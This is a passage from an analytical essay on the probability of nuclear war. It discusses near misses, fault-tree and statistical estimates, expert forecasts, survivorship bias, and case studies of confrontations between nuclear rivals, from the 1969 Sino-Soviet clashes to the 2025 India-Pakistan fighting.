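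Near misses can also make later ones less likely. Kalanyos (2026), in *What Luck Has to Do With It*, finds that the scares of 1983 made decision-makers more careful. Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he came to realise that many Soviet officials truly feared an American first strike. But Pelopidas disputes the assumption that nuclear weapons automatically frighten leaders into caution. Leaders cannot learn from a danger they never hear about, and Petrov's decision stayed secret for years. Organisations may be slower to learn. NORAD tightened its standards of evidence after the 1979 alarm but had another false alarm within seven months, although the backup sensors caught that one too.

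### How to study wars that did not happen

There are too few close calls for ordinary statistics, so Bennett recommends case studies. The main technique is *process tracing*, reconstructing an event step by step to find out how it moved towards nuclear use and why it stopped. He also recommends studying "negative cases", in which leaders had similar reasons to consider nuclear weapons but apparently did not. Without them, it is easy to misjudge the causes. For example, a researcher who looked only at Able Archer might decide that military exercises are very dangerous, without noticing the many that alarmed nobody.

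Bennett lists twelve situations in which leaders considered using nuclear weapons, from the Berlin crisis of 1948 to the Middle East war of 1973. In several of the most serious, including Korea and Vietnam, a nuclear power faced a conventional war with heavy losses against an opponent without nuclear weapons. These cases show that leaders will consider using the bomb, but they are not evidence about *mutual* deterrence. The list has no entry after 1973, perhaps because leaders became more careful or because later records are still secret.

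A second list covers possible accidental or unauthorised use and has thirteen entries by Bennett's count. The Cuban crisis is one entry, although it included twelve separate incidents. The definition covers false alarms that reached senior leaders or raised the alert level of nuclear forces. Petrov's alarm, one of the most famous near misses, is not on the list, presumably because he stopped it before it did either.

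The known cases are also a biased sample. Most are American, because the United States has released the most documents. Soviet cases come largely from memoirs and Western intelligence, and researchers know very little about close calls in China, Israel or North Korea. The Soviet submarine commanders tried to suppress the story of B-59 for decades. Bennett therefore treats the public record as a lower bound on the danger. But participants sometimes exaggerate, so the record can also include incidents that were less dangerous than they claimed.

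Survival also biases the evidence. Pelopidas argues in *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* (2020) that this bias has distorted scholarship on nuclear weapons. If B-59 had started a nuclear war, there might be few historians left to study it, and they would be unlikely to debate whether nuclear weapons had kept the peace.

### What follows when a barrier holds

A near miss is evidence that events could have led to war and that a barrier stopped them. How worrying it is depends on how many barriers were left, including the one that held, and on whether they would have failed together. Suppose each barrier has a 10 percent chance of failing, independently of the others.

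| Barriers left | Chance of war in one incident | Chance of at least one war in ten incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 65% |
| 2 | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1% |

The world would have been lucky to survive ten incidents if each had come down to the last barrier, but survival would be no surprise if each had three barriers left. Lewis and colleagues disagree with Tertrais largely about which case is closer to the truth. When Petrov's alarm sounded, at least three barriers remained (Petrov, his superiors and Andropov), though nobody knows how likely each was to fail. Estimating a yearly risk of war from such incidents requires further assumptions, which the next section examines.

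We also learn little about a barrier's reliability from a few successes. Suppose we start by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. If the barrier then holds in all of *n* tests, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that it fails the next one at 1/(*n* + 2). That is 33 percent after one success, 14 percent after five and still about 5 percent after twenty. Petrov's decision alone therefore gives little assurance that another officer would decide the same way.

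The same formula applies to near misses that remain secret. The Soviet command-and-control expert Valery Yarynich said that false alarms were frequent. If so, Soviet officers had many more chances to make a fatal mistake than we know of, and they avoided it each time. Discovering another hundred false alarms would therefore lower our estimate of the warning system's reliability but raise our estimate of how well the people using it handled its errors.

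Barriers can also fail together. In January 1961 an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Three safety mechanisms on one of them failed, and only a low-voltage switch prevented an explosion. Katzenstein adds that the same switch failed more than twenty times over the next twenty years. If the three mechanisms had been independent and each failed in one accident in a thousand, all three would fail together in only one accident in a billion. The break-up of the plane far more likely caused all three failures. An explosion would not necessarily have started a war, but a single event could also cause several of the barriers against war to fail together.

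In a crisis, people are tired, communications break down, and officers expect an attack. Suppose that three barriers stand between a false alarm and war, and that each fails 1 percent of the time in calm periods and 30 percent in a crisis. All three would then fail in one in a million calm-period alarms, but in 2.7 percent of crisis alarms. If 5 percent of alarms come during crises, the overall risk is about 0.14 percent per alarm, almost all of it from crises. Someone who knew only each barrier's average failure rate, 2.45 percent, and assumed that the barriers fail independently would estimate the risk at 0.0015 percent, about one-ninetieth of the true figure.

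The false alarms of 1979 and 1995 are weaker evidence of danger than the Cuban incidents because they came at calmer times, although some details of the Cuban incidents are uncertain. In 1983, Petrov's false alarm and the Able Archer war scare came six weeks apart, and probably neither was close to causing a war by itself. If the false alarm had come during Able Archer, it would have reached officers who were already watching for an attack and whose leader was in hospital on dialysis.

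## Estimating the odds of a war that did not happen

The fact that the superpowers avoided nuclear war is only weak evidence that the yearly risk was 0.1 percent rather than 1 percent. They had a 63 percent chance of getting through the 46 years from 1945 to 1991 without one at the higher risk, and a 96 percent chance at the lower. Someone who thought the two risks equally likely in 1945 should have been only 60 percent confident by 1991 that the lower one was correct.

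### What survival rules out

A long period without nuclear war is better evidence against very high risks than against lower ones. If the risk had been 10 percent a year, the chance of no nuclear war in the 46 years of the Cold War would have been below 1 percent. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the yearly risk *u* at which *n* years without nuclear war would have had only a 5 percent chance, so (1 − *u*)^*n* = 0.05. This makes *u* approximately 3/*n*, which is about 6.5 percent for those 46 years and 3.7 percent for the 81 years to 2026.

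These figures are upper limits, so the true risk could be far lower. The limit also falls slowly, reaching 1 percent after about 300 years without a war and 0.1 percent after about 3,000.

### Fault trees

Although there has been no nuclear war, some of the steps towards one have happened. The American cryptographer Martin Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, compares each year to a coin toss in which heads means war. A run of tails is less reassuring if the coin sometimes teeters on its edge before falling, as it did during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

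Hellman uses the Concorde as an example from engineering. Before July 2000 no Concorde had crashed, so measured by deaths it was the safest airliner in the world. But its tyres failed at least ten times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures punctured a fuel tank. In the crash that July, a tyre burst, a piece of it ruptured a tank, and the fuel caught fire. Engineers could have seen the danger beforehand by studying the earlier tyre failures and punctured tanks.

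A *fault tree* sets out the steps that lead to a disaster and gives each a probability. Hellman's course handout *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012) has a simple one, which covers only wars that start with a crisis over Cuba.

| Step | Probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| An event that could cause a crisis | 6% a year | Three in 50 years |
| The event causes a crisis | 1 in 3 | One of the three did |
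| Someone uses a nuclear weapon | 10–50% | Participants' views of 1962 |
| Full-scale nuclear war follows | 10–50% | Judgement |

Multiplying the four numbers gives a probability of 0.02 to 0.5 percent a year. The three events were the deployment of American missiles in Turkey that led to the 1962 crisis, Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and American plans for missile defences in Eastern Europe.

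The first two steps provide less information than they seem to because both figures come from the same three events. Multiplying them cancels the threes and leaves one crisis in 50 years, which is statistically compatible with an average rate anywhere from one every 9 years to one every 2,000. The third step depends on whose judgment one accepts. McGeorge Bundy put the risk in 1962 at about 1 percent, but Hellman discounts this because Kennedy's advisers did not know about the Soviet nuclear torpedoes and gave little thought to battlefield weapons in Cuba. Using Bundy's figure as the low end for this step would lower the bottom of the final range from 0.02 to 0.002 percent.

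Hellman later made a rougher estimate of the risk of nuclear war from all causes, about 1 percent a year. He considers 10 percent too high because the world had survived 66 years of nuclear deterrence, and 0.1 percent too low because a thousand years would include about 15 crises like the Cuban one, at least one of which would probably end in nuclear war. This lower limit holds only if such crises are very dangerous. If one occurs every 66 years, Kennedy's odds of between one in three and even imply a risk of 0.5 to 0.8 percent a year, but Bundy's 1 percent implies only 0.015 percent.

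Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, studied the narrower danger that the United States or Russia would mistake a false alarm for an attack and launch its missiles. In the American system, a signal from one kind of sensor leads to a first conference of officers, and confirmation from a second kind leads to a second conference. If the threat still looks real, a third conference brings in the president. Each year from 1977 to 1983, there were between 43 and 255 first conferences and either none or two second conferences. The United States has had no known third conference, but Yeltsin's deliberations over the Norwegian rocket in 1995 were roughly equivalent to one.

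The model assumes that the Russian system works in much the same way. It puts the chance of a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis at 0 to 6 percent a year, with 2 percent most likely, and its length at 13 to 30 days. During a crisis, a single unexplained signal might be enough to reach the president. The model was run 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random from the ranges judged credible.

The median result was a 0.9 percent yearly risk of a mistaken launch. The mean was 2 percent because some combinations of inputs gave very high risks, and 90 percent of the results were between 0.02 and 7 percent. Under the assumption that leaders would never believe an alarm in calm times, the median fell to 0.3 percent and the mean to 1 percent. Crises therefore accounted for about half of the mean risk, although the two countries were in crisis less than 0.2 percent of the time in the model.

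These figures probably overstate the danger they cover. For steps that had never happened, such as a president's decision to launch on a false alarm, Barrett and his co-authors used the reasoning behind Laplace's rule of succession. With one harmless case on record, that method puts the average chance of a launch in the next case at one in three. Oddly, if there had been fewer false alarms, each one would be more likely to reach the president in the model, because officers would have safely dismissed fewer of them. Barrett and his co-authors concede that some of their inputs are probably too high, but add that the model leaves out many ways a mistaken launch could happen.

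Fault trees are more useful for comparing policies, since an error in the inputs affects both sides of the comparison. In this model, keeping both countries' missile submarines far from each other's coasts cuts the median risk from 0.9 to 0.3 percent by giving leaders more time to check a warning. Governments seem to make little use of such methods. RAND, an American research organisation, found that the United States did not appear to have a consistent way of assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war.

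### Counting incidents

Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, tried to cover every route to nuclear war between states. They found 14, which fall into two groups. In one, a government strikes first on purpose because it feels threatened. In the other, it launches because it wrongly believes that a nuclear attack on it has begun. The total yearly rate is

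λ = λ_T × P_T + λ_F × P_F

where λ_T is how often serious threats arise and P_T is the chance that one leads to a first strike. λ_F and P_F are the same quantities for false beliefs about an attack.

They also collected 60 historical incidents that might have led to nuclear war, but they declined to calculate a probability from them because that would require judging how close each incident came, and experts such as Lewis and Tertrais disagree about that. The result depends heavily on this judgment. Sixty incidents in 72 years is about 0.8 a year, so the yearly risk was about 0.8 percent if the average incident had a 1 percent chance of causing a nuclear war, but about 0.008 percent if the average chance was 0.01 percent. Bennett also doubts that case studies can produce clear estimates, though he thinks they can show which dangers deserve more attention.

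### Asking experts

Another approach is to ask well-informed people for an estimate and let them weigh the evidence however they like. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), the largest survey of nuclear specialists, asked for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median answer was 5 percent among 110 specialists and 1 percent among 41 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. A sample of the American public gave 10 percent.

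The specialists and superforecasters took the surveys seriously, typically spending nine hours on them. But most of the evidence that some people forecast world events well comes from questions settled within six months, and nobody has a track record of predicting nuclear wars twenty years ahead.

We also learn little when a forecast event does not happen. In 2005, 79 security specialists gave a median 20 percent chance of a nuclear attack somewhere within ten years, and most of them expected terrorists to be the attackers. No attack came, but we would expect that result four times out of five even if the estimate were right.

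Other forecasts depend on a condition that is never met. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, American intelligence judged in 2022 that there was a 50 percent chance Russia would use tactical nuclear weapons if Ukraine encircled its troops in Kherson. The Russians withdrew from the city first, so the estimate was never tested. It still seems to have mattered, since fear of Russian nuclear use set off a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow, as the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) recounts.

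The Carnegie researchers held workshops in 2024 at which 36 experts estimated how imaginary crises in 2029 might escalate. Each crisis began with 25 deaths and involved the United States and either China, Russia or North Korea. The experts estimated the chance of moving from each stage to the next: 100 more deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, its use of a nuclear weapon in the region, American nuclear use, and a nuclear attack on an American state. They disagreed enormously, including about which routes to escalation were most likely.

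A long chain of steps magnifies disagreement. Suppose one expert gives each of the five steps a 20 percent chance and another gives each a 60 percent chance. The first puts the risk of an attack on an American state at 0.03 percent and the second at about 8 percent, more than 200 times as high. People can disagree even more on short questions. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear explosion over London in the following month, and the highest estimate was four million times the lowest.

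The newest survey, *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026), reports that 22 percent of 447 foreign-policy and forecasting experts, questioned in late 2025, expected a state or terrorist group to use nuclear weapons within ten years. More than 40 percent expected a world war. These figures are the shares of experts who expected each event, and they are easy to misread as the probability of the event. If every respondent had put the chance of nuclear use at 22 percent, presumably none would have said they expected it.

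### Why the answers differ

Converted to yearly risks, the main estimates are as follows.

| Source | Event | Risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hellman's handout | Full-scale war from a crisis over Cuba | 0.02–0.5% |
| Hellman, later estimate | Major nuclear war from any cause | about 1% |
| Barrett and colleagues | Mistaken launch by the US or Russia | 0.9% (median) |
| Williams and colleagues, specialists | At least 10 million deaths | about 0.25% |
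| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | At least 10 million deaths | about 0.05% |

Some, but not all, of the spread comes from asking about different events. A mistaken launch is only one way for a nuclear war to start, yet Barrett's median for it is more than three times the specialists' figure for all causes. Both can be right only if most mistaken launches would kill fewer than 10 million people, which seems unlikely for arsenals of this size. Barrett's method probably pushes that median up. The specialists may be too optimistic, since many who gave low estimates relied on the long success of deterrence, which is itself in question.

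A yearly risk of 0.05 to 1 percent therefore seems defensible. Over the 46 years of the Cold War, that range implies a total risk of between 2 and 37 percent. The peace looks robust at the low end, but at the high end the world avoided a war that had more than a one-in-three chance of happening.

### Only survivors can look back

A *selection effect* may make the past look safer than it was. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argue in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that observers always find their own planet intact, however common planet-destroying disasters are. The long survival of life on Earth is therefore poor evidence that such disasters are rare.

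Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, gives a formula for the size of the effect. Let P be the prior probability of a catastrophe in some past period, and Q the probability that observers survive it. For someone who exists now and has no other evidence, the probability that it happened is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Suppose the probability of catastrophe is P = 0.5 and the probability that observers remain after one is Q = 0.1. Out of 1,000 worlds, 500 have no catastrophe, and all of these have observers. The other 500 have a catastrophe, and only 50 of them still have observers. So 50 of the 550 worlds with observers, or 9 percent, had a catastrophe. Observers who took 9 percent as the risk would understate the true 50 percent by a factor of 5.5.

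The formula does not apply directly to the Cold War, because we have other evidence and know that no nuclear war took place. But the same reasoning affects how much we can learn from that fact. If there were no selection effect, 46 years without nuclear war would be about ten times as likely at a yearly risk of 0.1 percent as at 5 percent, which would be strong evidence for the lower figure. If a nuclear war would have left no observers, every observer would see 46 such years whatever the risk had been, so those years would be no evidence about the risk. With Q = 0.1, an observer is only about twice as likely to see them at the lower risk as at the higher one.

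But most nuclear wars would leave many survivors. The 1960 estimate of 600 million deaths was about a fifth of the world's population. If Q is the share of people who survive, that estimate implies a Q of about 0.8, and the quiet years are still about eight times as likely at the lower risk. In Ćirković's example, changing Q from 0.1 to 0.8 reduces the understatement from 5.5-fold to about 1.1-fold. If Q is instead the chance that anybody survives to look back, it is higher still. The understatement would be larger for a war at the peak of the arsenals in the 1980s if crop failures then killed most of the survivors.

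Philosophers also dispute whether survivors should discount their survival as evidence. In an example associated with the philosopher John Leslie, a prisoner faces a firing squad of expert marksmen, and every one misses. The prisoner could not have lived to observe any other outcome, but it still seems reasonable to conclude that the marksmen probably meant to miss. By the same logic, people who lived through the Cold War can treat their survival as evidence that the danger was lower than they had feared.

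It would be strange if a woman born in 1940 and her grandson born in 1990 had to draw different conclusions from the same history book. Still, the opposing view is more tempting for people born afterwards, like the grandson, who might never have existed if there had been a war. The dispute matters less for nuclear war than for disasters that would kill everyone, because many people would probably survive a nuclear war.

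The selection effect also distorts some evidence more than other evidence. Almost any surviving world would have records of false alarms that officers dismissed at the first conference, so counts of them are fairly reliable. The effect most distorts evidence about the last step before war, because survivors will mostly find cases in which somebody held back.

### How small risks add up

James Schlesinger, a former US Secretary of Defense, said that the United States would need nuclear deterrence "more or less in perpetuity". Whether relying on it for that long is safe depends on how the yearly risk of nuclear war changes over time. Hellman calculates that a child born today has a 25 percent chance of a nuclear war within an 85-year lifetime if the risk stays at a third of a percent a year, and a 92 percent chance if it stays at 3 percent.

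When the yearly risks are small, the chance of avoiding war is close to e^(−S), where S is their sum. S grows without limit if the risk is constant, but stays finite if the risk falls fast enough. All three cases below start with a risk of 1 percent a year.

| Path of the yearly risk | No war in 100 years | No war ever |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 37% | 0% |
| Falls by 2% of its value each year | 65% | 61% |
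| Falls by 0.01 percentage points each year, to zero | 60% | 60% |

Baum and colleagues mention a 1989 model by Avenhaus and others in which the risk drops by a fixed amount each year. In these examples, the chance of war is still substantial even when the risk falls over time, and most of the danger comes in the early decades.

It is hard to tell whether the real risk is falling, because it varies so much over time. Hellman thinks that the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably contained more than 10 percent of all the risk in 66 years. If so, a calm decade may only mean that no such month has occurred. Williams and colleagues describe a 2022 forecasting tournament in which 12 specialists in catastrophic risks estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity. Their median forecasts were 1 percent by 2030, 3.4 percent by 2050 and 8 percent by 2100. Each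 works out at 0.11 or 0.12 percent a year, so the forecasts imply almost no decline this century. If the risk stayed at 0.11 percent a year for 300 years, the chance of such a war would be about 28 percent.

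## Other nuclear rivals: do the same patterns hold?

The United States and the Soviet Union had an ocean between them and no disputed border. Other nuclear rivals have had disputed borders. India and Pakistan have fought over Kashmir since 1947, and Chinese and Soviet troops killed each other on their border in 1969. These rivalries test deterrence under harder conditions, and there are now enough nuclear states to compare pairs of them statistically.

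### Pairs of states with the bomb

Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, compared pairs of nuclear states with all other pairs of states. When both states had nuclear weapons, the odds of war between them fell steeply, but the two states took more risks in smaller disputes. When only one had them, wars and lesser disputes both became more likely. Rauchhaus read these findings as support for the stability-instability paradox.

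The estimate for war was implausible. As Bell and Miller (2015) note in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, it implied that nuclear pairs were some 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. In a 2013 post, Bell and Miller attributed this to a computational error, which they found by rerunning the original data and code. Using methods they considered more suitable, they found that nuclear pairs were not significantly less likely to fight wars. These pairs were also not more likely to clash at low levels, once the analysis accounted for how much each pair had fought before getting nuclear weapons.

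"Not significantly" is a weak finding here because there are so few cases. *No paradox here?* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021) counts pair-years, each of which is one pair of states observed for one year. *Tempting Fate*, Avey's book on why states without nuclear weapons confront states that have them, gives the number of wars. Combining the two counts gives only rough rates, because the wars are counted from 1945 and the pair-years from 1954.

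| Who has nuclear weapons | Pairs | Pair-years | Wars | Wars per 10,000 pair-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state | 13,813 | 513,622 | 19 | 0.4 |
| One state | 1,627 | 51,484 | 16 | 3.1 |
| Both states | 44 | 1,115 | 1 (Kargil, 1999) | 9.0 |

If nuclear pairs fought at the same rate as non-nuclear pairs, we would expect 0.04 wars in 1,115 pair-years, so even without the Kargil War, the record could not have shown that nuclear weapons prevent war. The usual 95 percent upper bound on the annual rate, 3/*n*, would have been 0.27 percent, about 70 times the non-nuclear rate.

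The table doesn't show that nuclear weapons cause wars either. Most of the non-nuclear pairs are like Tanzania and Turkey, which have nothing to fight about and could hardly reach each other. The nuclear pairs differ so much that their average describes neither the friendly nor the hostile ones well. In Bailo and Goldsmith's data, 25 of the 44 nuclear pairs had no conflict, including Britain and France. India and Pakistan averaged 3.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, and the next most hostile pair, the United States and China, averaged 1.1.

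Bell and Miller also found that low-level conflict was more common when only one of two states had nuclear weapons. They thought nuclear states were acquiring wider interests and starting disputes with new opponents, rather than relying on the bomb to protect them while they attacked stronger ones. But Suh (2023), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, showed that the evidence that nuclear weapons embolden states depends heavily on including every pair of states and treating them as a single sample.

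### Rivals who choose to arm

A government that expects to fight a neighbour has more reason to build nuclear weapons, so nuclear rivals might clash often even if the weapons had no effect. Other factors make war between nuclear states less likely, whether or not the weapons deter it. As Bell and Miller point out, most nuclear states are far apart, and great powers already have good reason to avoid a costly conventional war with each other.

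An analysis published by the Rising Powers Initiative found that a state's risk of being attacked rises as it gets closer to having nuclear weapons, because its rivals want to settle their disputes while they still have the advantage. The Israeli and American bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 is a recent example of such an attack. Once a state has the weapons, the risk drops sharply, but not below the risk for states that never sought them. The bomb's apparent value as a deterrent therefore depends on whether a nuclear state is compared with itself the year before it got the bomb or with states that never tried to get one.

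Bailo and Goldsmith tried to get around these problems with *synthetic control*, a method that builds an artificial comparison case from a weighted mix of real ones. They chose the weights so that the mix matched a pair of states' record of conflict before both had nuclear weapons, and then compared the mix with the real pair afterwards. Their comparison case for India and Pakistan was 57 percent Egypt and Israel, 32 percent Greece and Turkey, and 11 percent Nicaragua and Costa Rica, with a very small share of Chile and Argentina.

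After 1990, the study's date for Pakistan's bomb, conflict between India and Pakistan jumped, while conflict in the synthetic pair hardly changed. The study found no such jump for China and India after 1988. For the United States and North Korea, conflict after 2006 was lower than in the synthetic pair, though the data cover only four years. So one of the three rivalries became more violent, as the paradox predicts.

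Even that one is doubtful. An insurgency in Kashmir began in the late 1980s, at almost the same time as the supposed effect of the bomb. More than half of the synthetic pair came from Egypt and Israel, which signed a peace treaty in 1979, so the comparison may be too peaceful. The scale gives its highest fatality score to any conflict with at least 1,000 deaths, so it counts the Kargil War as equal to the deadlier wars of 1965 and 1971. The two countries clashed more regularly after 1990, but the number of soldiers killed in their worst wars did not increase.

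### Do nuclear threats work?

*Compellence* means trying to make a rival change what it is already doing, for example by giving up territory, and it is usually harder than deterrence. If nuclear weapons were good for compellence, rivalries between nuclear states would be more dangerous, because each state could use threats to overturn the status quo.

The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann tested this with 50 compellent threats by nuclear states, taken from a dataset of military threats. They found that these threats worked no better than those of states without nuclear weapons, and that a larger arsenal gave no advantage against a nuclear-armed target. They argue that the threatener seldom has enough at stake to make nuclear use believable, can usually achieve its aim with conventional forces, and would face a severe diplomatic backlash for using the bomb. However, Matthew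 Kroenig, another political scientist, studied 20 crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons and found that the side with more of them was more likely to prevail.

Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb?*, object that neither dataset tests nuclear threats, because in most of the cases nobody made one and nuclear weapons didn't affect the result. They searched for demands backed by an explicit or tacit threat of nuclear use and found only ten since 1945. Three plausibly succeeded: the American threat to Japan after Hiroshima, the Cuban missile crisis (in which both sides gave something up), and the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969.

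Three successes in ten is a 30 percent rate, but with so few cases the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. The ten cases are also unusual, because a government that cares little about a dispute will usually give way before anyone mentions nuclear weapons. Those still in the crisis when the threat comes tend to be about equally determined, so the number of warheads on each side is a poor guide to who will win. Downes and Glaser expect the outcome to depend on what each government learns during the crisis about how much the other cares. The exception is a threat that takes the target by surprise, as at Hiroshima, because the target had no chance to back out earlier.

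The historian Francis Gavin has argued that documents are a better guide to such questions than statistics. Sechser and Fuhrmann defended their methods on Good Authority, a political science website. But ten cases are too few for statistics, so researchers have to read the documents.

### When only one side has the bomb

Avey lists sixteen wars between nuclear and non-nuclear states from 1945 to 2010, even though a state that cannot retaliate in kind should be the easiest to deter. Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in 1973, Vietnam fought China in 1979, and Serbia defied the United States and its allies in 1999. Often the non-nuclear state started the confrontation, or refused concessions that would have let it keep its government and territory.

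Avey argues that these governments did think about their enemy's nuclear weapons and took care not to give the enemy a good reason to use them. A nuclear strike, even against a defenceless target, may destroy what the two sides are fighting over, harm friendly countries, bring in new enemies and encourage others to build bombs. Those risks are enough to prevent a strike as long as the nuclear state is not in serious danger. Egypt in 1973, for example, could fight to recover the Sinai Peninsula without threatening Israel's survival.

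Oddly, this implies that a militarily weak state has more freedom to fight a nuclear power than a strong state does, because it threatens its enemy less. Wars against nuclear powers should therefore happen mostly when the nuclear power also has much stronger conventional forces.

Nuclear weapons seem to make opponents more careful. *Nuclear weapons as shields* (Beardsley and Asal, 2009) examined all international crises from 1945 to 2000 and found that opponents of nuclear states were more restrained in turning to violence, though crises were about as common as ever. Together with Avey's cases, this suggests that the bomb protects a state's survival fairly well and its lesser interests much less.

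### Four confrontations

The table lists four confrontations involving nuclear rivals. In the Ukraine war, the rivals are Russia and NATO, since Ukraine has no nuclear weapons.

| | Trigger | Level reached | Nuclear signals | What limited or ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China and the Soviet Union, 1969 | Chinese ambush on a disputed island | Two border battles and some smaller clashes | Soviet press threats, practice bombing runs, questions to other governments about a strike | Mao halted the fighting; China later agreed to talks |
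| India and Pakistan, 1999 | Pakistani troops crossed the line dividing Kashmir | Local war with over 1,000 deaths | Mainly verbal warnings | Indian advances, Indian restraint and American pressure on Pakistan |
| Russia and NATO, from 2022 | Russian invasion of Ukraine | Full-scale war in Ukraine, but none between Russia and NATO | Repeated Russian threats | Each side avoided direct attacks on the other; the war itself continued |
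| India and Pakistan, 2025 | Gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir | Four days of air, missile and drone attacks | Few and ambiguous | A ceasefire, with the American role in dispute |

**The Sino-Soviet clashes.** On 2 March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao Island, in a border river, and killed about thirty soldiers. After a larger battle on 15 March, Mao told his forces to stop. According to Downes and Glaser, Mao had meant only to discourage Soviet provocations and thought the island too unimportant to cause a serious crisis. Soviet leaders were shocked and feared that a huge Chinese army would follow.

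The Soviet Union threatened nuclear retaliation, at first to prevent another attack and then to make China reopen talks on the border. In June Soviet bombers practised attacks on mock-ups of Chinese nuclear sites, and China did nothing. In August Soviet diplomats asked other governments, including the American one, how they would react to a real strike on those sites, and the director of the CIA told reporters about these enquiries. China began to evacuate people and industry from its cities and mobilised its border provinces. On 7 October it agreed to negotiate, but it conceded nothing in the talks.

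The Soviets may have frightened the Chinese partly by accident. When the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, flew home from a meeting in Beijing, no Soviet official met his plane, and the Chinese suspected that his colleagues did not share his more peaceful views. They then prepared for a surprise attack on 1 October, their national day, but none came.

The crisis is poor evidence for *mutual* deterrence, because Soviet leaders believed a first strike could destroy China's few nuclear weapons. They worried more about an endless conventional war against a far more populous country. Some historians also think American opposition discouraged them from striking.

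In the spring of 1999, a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops occupied mountain positions near Kargil, on India's side of the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir. India fought to retake the heights but kept its forces on its own side of the line, and President Bill Clinton pressed Pakistan's prime minister to withdraw.

Scholars disagree about why India held back. Gerchicoff (2013), in *Restraining Kargil*, considers nuclear deterrence the most convincing explanation. The political scientist Sumit Ganguly agrees, because he doubts that an angry public and a government facing an election would have let foreign opinion stop them. But V. P. Malik, then chief of the Indian army, said the politicians did want international support. Bailo and Goldsmith, who compare these accounts, think the available evidence cannot settle the matter. India could have had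 both motives, and Ganguly has to infer that deterrence mattered because Indian leaders never clearly said they were deterred.

**Ukraine.** When Russia invaded in February 2022, President Vladimir Putin warned anyone who interfered of consequences "you have never seen in history", as *Just Like Yesterday?* recounts. Downes and Glaser note that few people at first expected nuclear weapons to matter much, because both Putin and Western leaders thought Russia would win quickly. The danger grew when that quick victory did not come.

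The threats may have helped keep NATO troops out of the war, but they did not stop NATO countries from arming Ukraine or make Ukraine give in. In August 2024 Ukrainian troops seized part of Russia's Kursk region, and Russia responded with conventional forces. This mostly fits Avey's argument, since Ukraine was the weaker side and took a strip of borderland that did not endanger the Russian state. Deterrence also worked on Russia, which did not openly attack the NATO countries supplying Ukraine.

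**May 2025.** On 22 April gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck what it called militant camps, some of them well outside Kashmir in Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province. The two air forces fought, both sides sent drones, and by 10 May they were attacking each other's air bases. That day Pakistan's defence minister denied reports that the country's nuclear command body would meet. President Donald Trump then announced a ceasefire. Pakistan thanked him, while India insisted that the two armies had arranged it directly.

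In the 1999 Kargil war, India refused to cross the Line of Control, but in 2025 it bombed Pakistan's heartland. Either the Indian government had concluded that it could go further without provoking nuclear use, or it had become more willing to take the risk.

### Fighting below the limit

Nuclear rivals fight each other, but so far they have stopped well short of all-out war. In an extreme example from 2020, Chinese and Indian soldiers fought with clubs and stones on their Himalayan border, and at least twenty died.

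It is harder to tell how much nuclear weapons contributed. The Nautilus Institute's *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, a study of India's approach to these crises, treats it as certain that they helped to prevent a full-scale war with Pakistan. India and Pakistan fought three large wars between 1947 and 1971, but none in the 27 years before the 1998 nuclear tests or in the 27 years from the tests to 2025. Pakistan had no bomb for most of the earlier period.

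Outsiders often mattered too, and the United States was one in all four cases. It made the Soviet enquiries public in 1969, pressed Pakistan in 1999, kept its own troops out of Ukraine, and at least encouraged the ceasefire in 2025. India and Pakistan can each accept a way out that Washington offers without seeming to surrender to the other. The superpowers had no more powerful country to do this for them in 1962, and any future pair of leading rivals would also lack one.

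### Is the paradox real?

These cases give the stability-instability paradox only weak support. The Sino-Soviet clashes resemble it, since Mao felt free to attack because he thought a border skirmish would stay small. But his confidence came from the low stakes, not from a stable nuclear balance. Bailo and Goldsmith's data on superpower conflict don't clearly fit the paradox either. Conflict rose after 1945, while only the Americans had the bomb, and did not clearly jump again once the Soviets had it too.

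Kargil is the usual example, but researchers disagree about whether nuclear weapons encouraged Pakistan at all. An article on the security website War on the Rocks argues that they did not, in reply to the analysts Ankit Panda and Vipin Narang, who think the weapons for a time made Pakistan pursue its existing aims more vigorously.

Even if the bomb did embolden Pakistan, it may have done so in nearly the opposite way to the one Snyder described. In his account, a state starts a small war because it is confident that nuclear weapons won't be used. In a 2015 extension of his work on brinkmanship, Robert Powell suggested that Pakistan could attack because India lacked that confidence and so would not use its larger army. Making nuclear war less likely could therefore encourage attacks like the one at Kargil if Snyder is right, but discourage them if Powell is right, because India would be freer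 to hit back.

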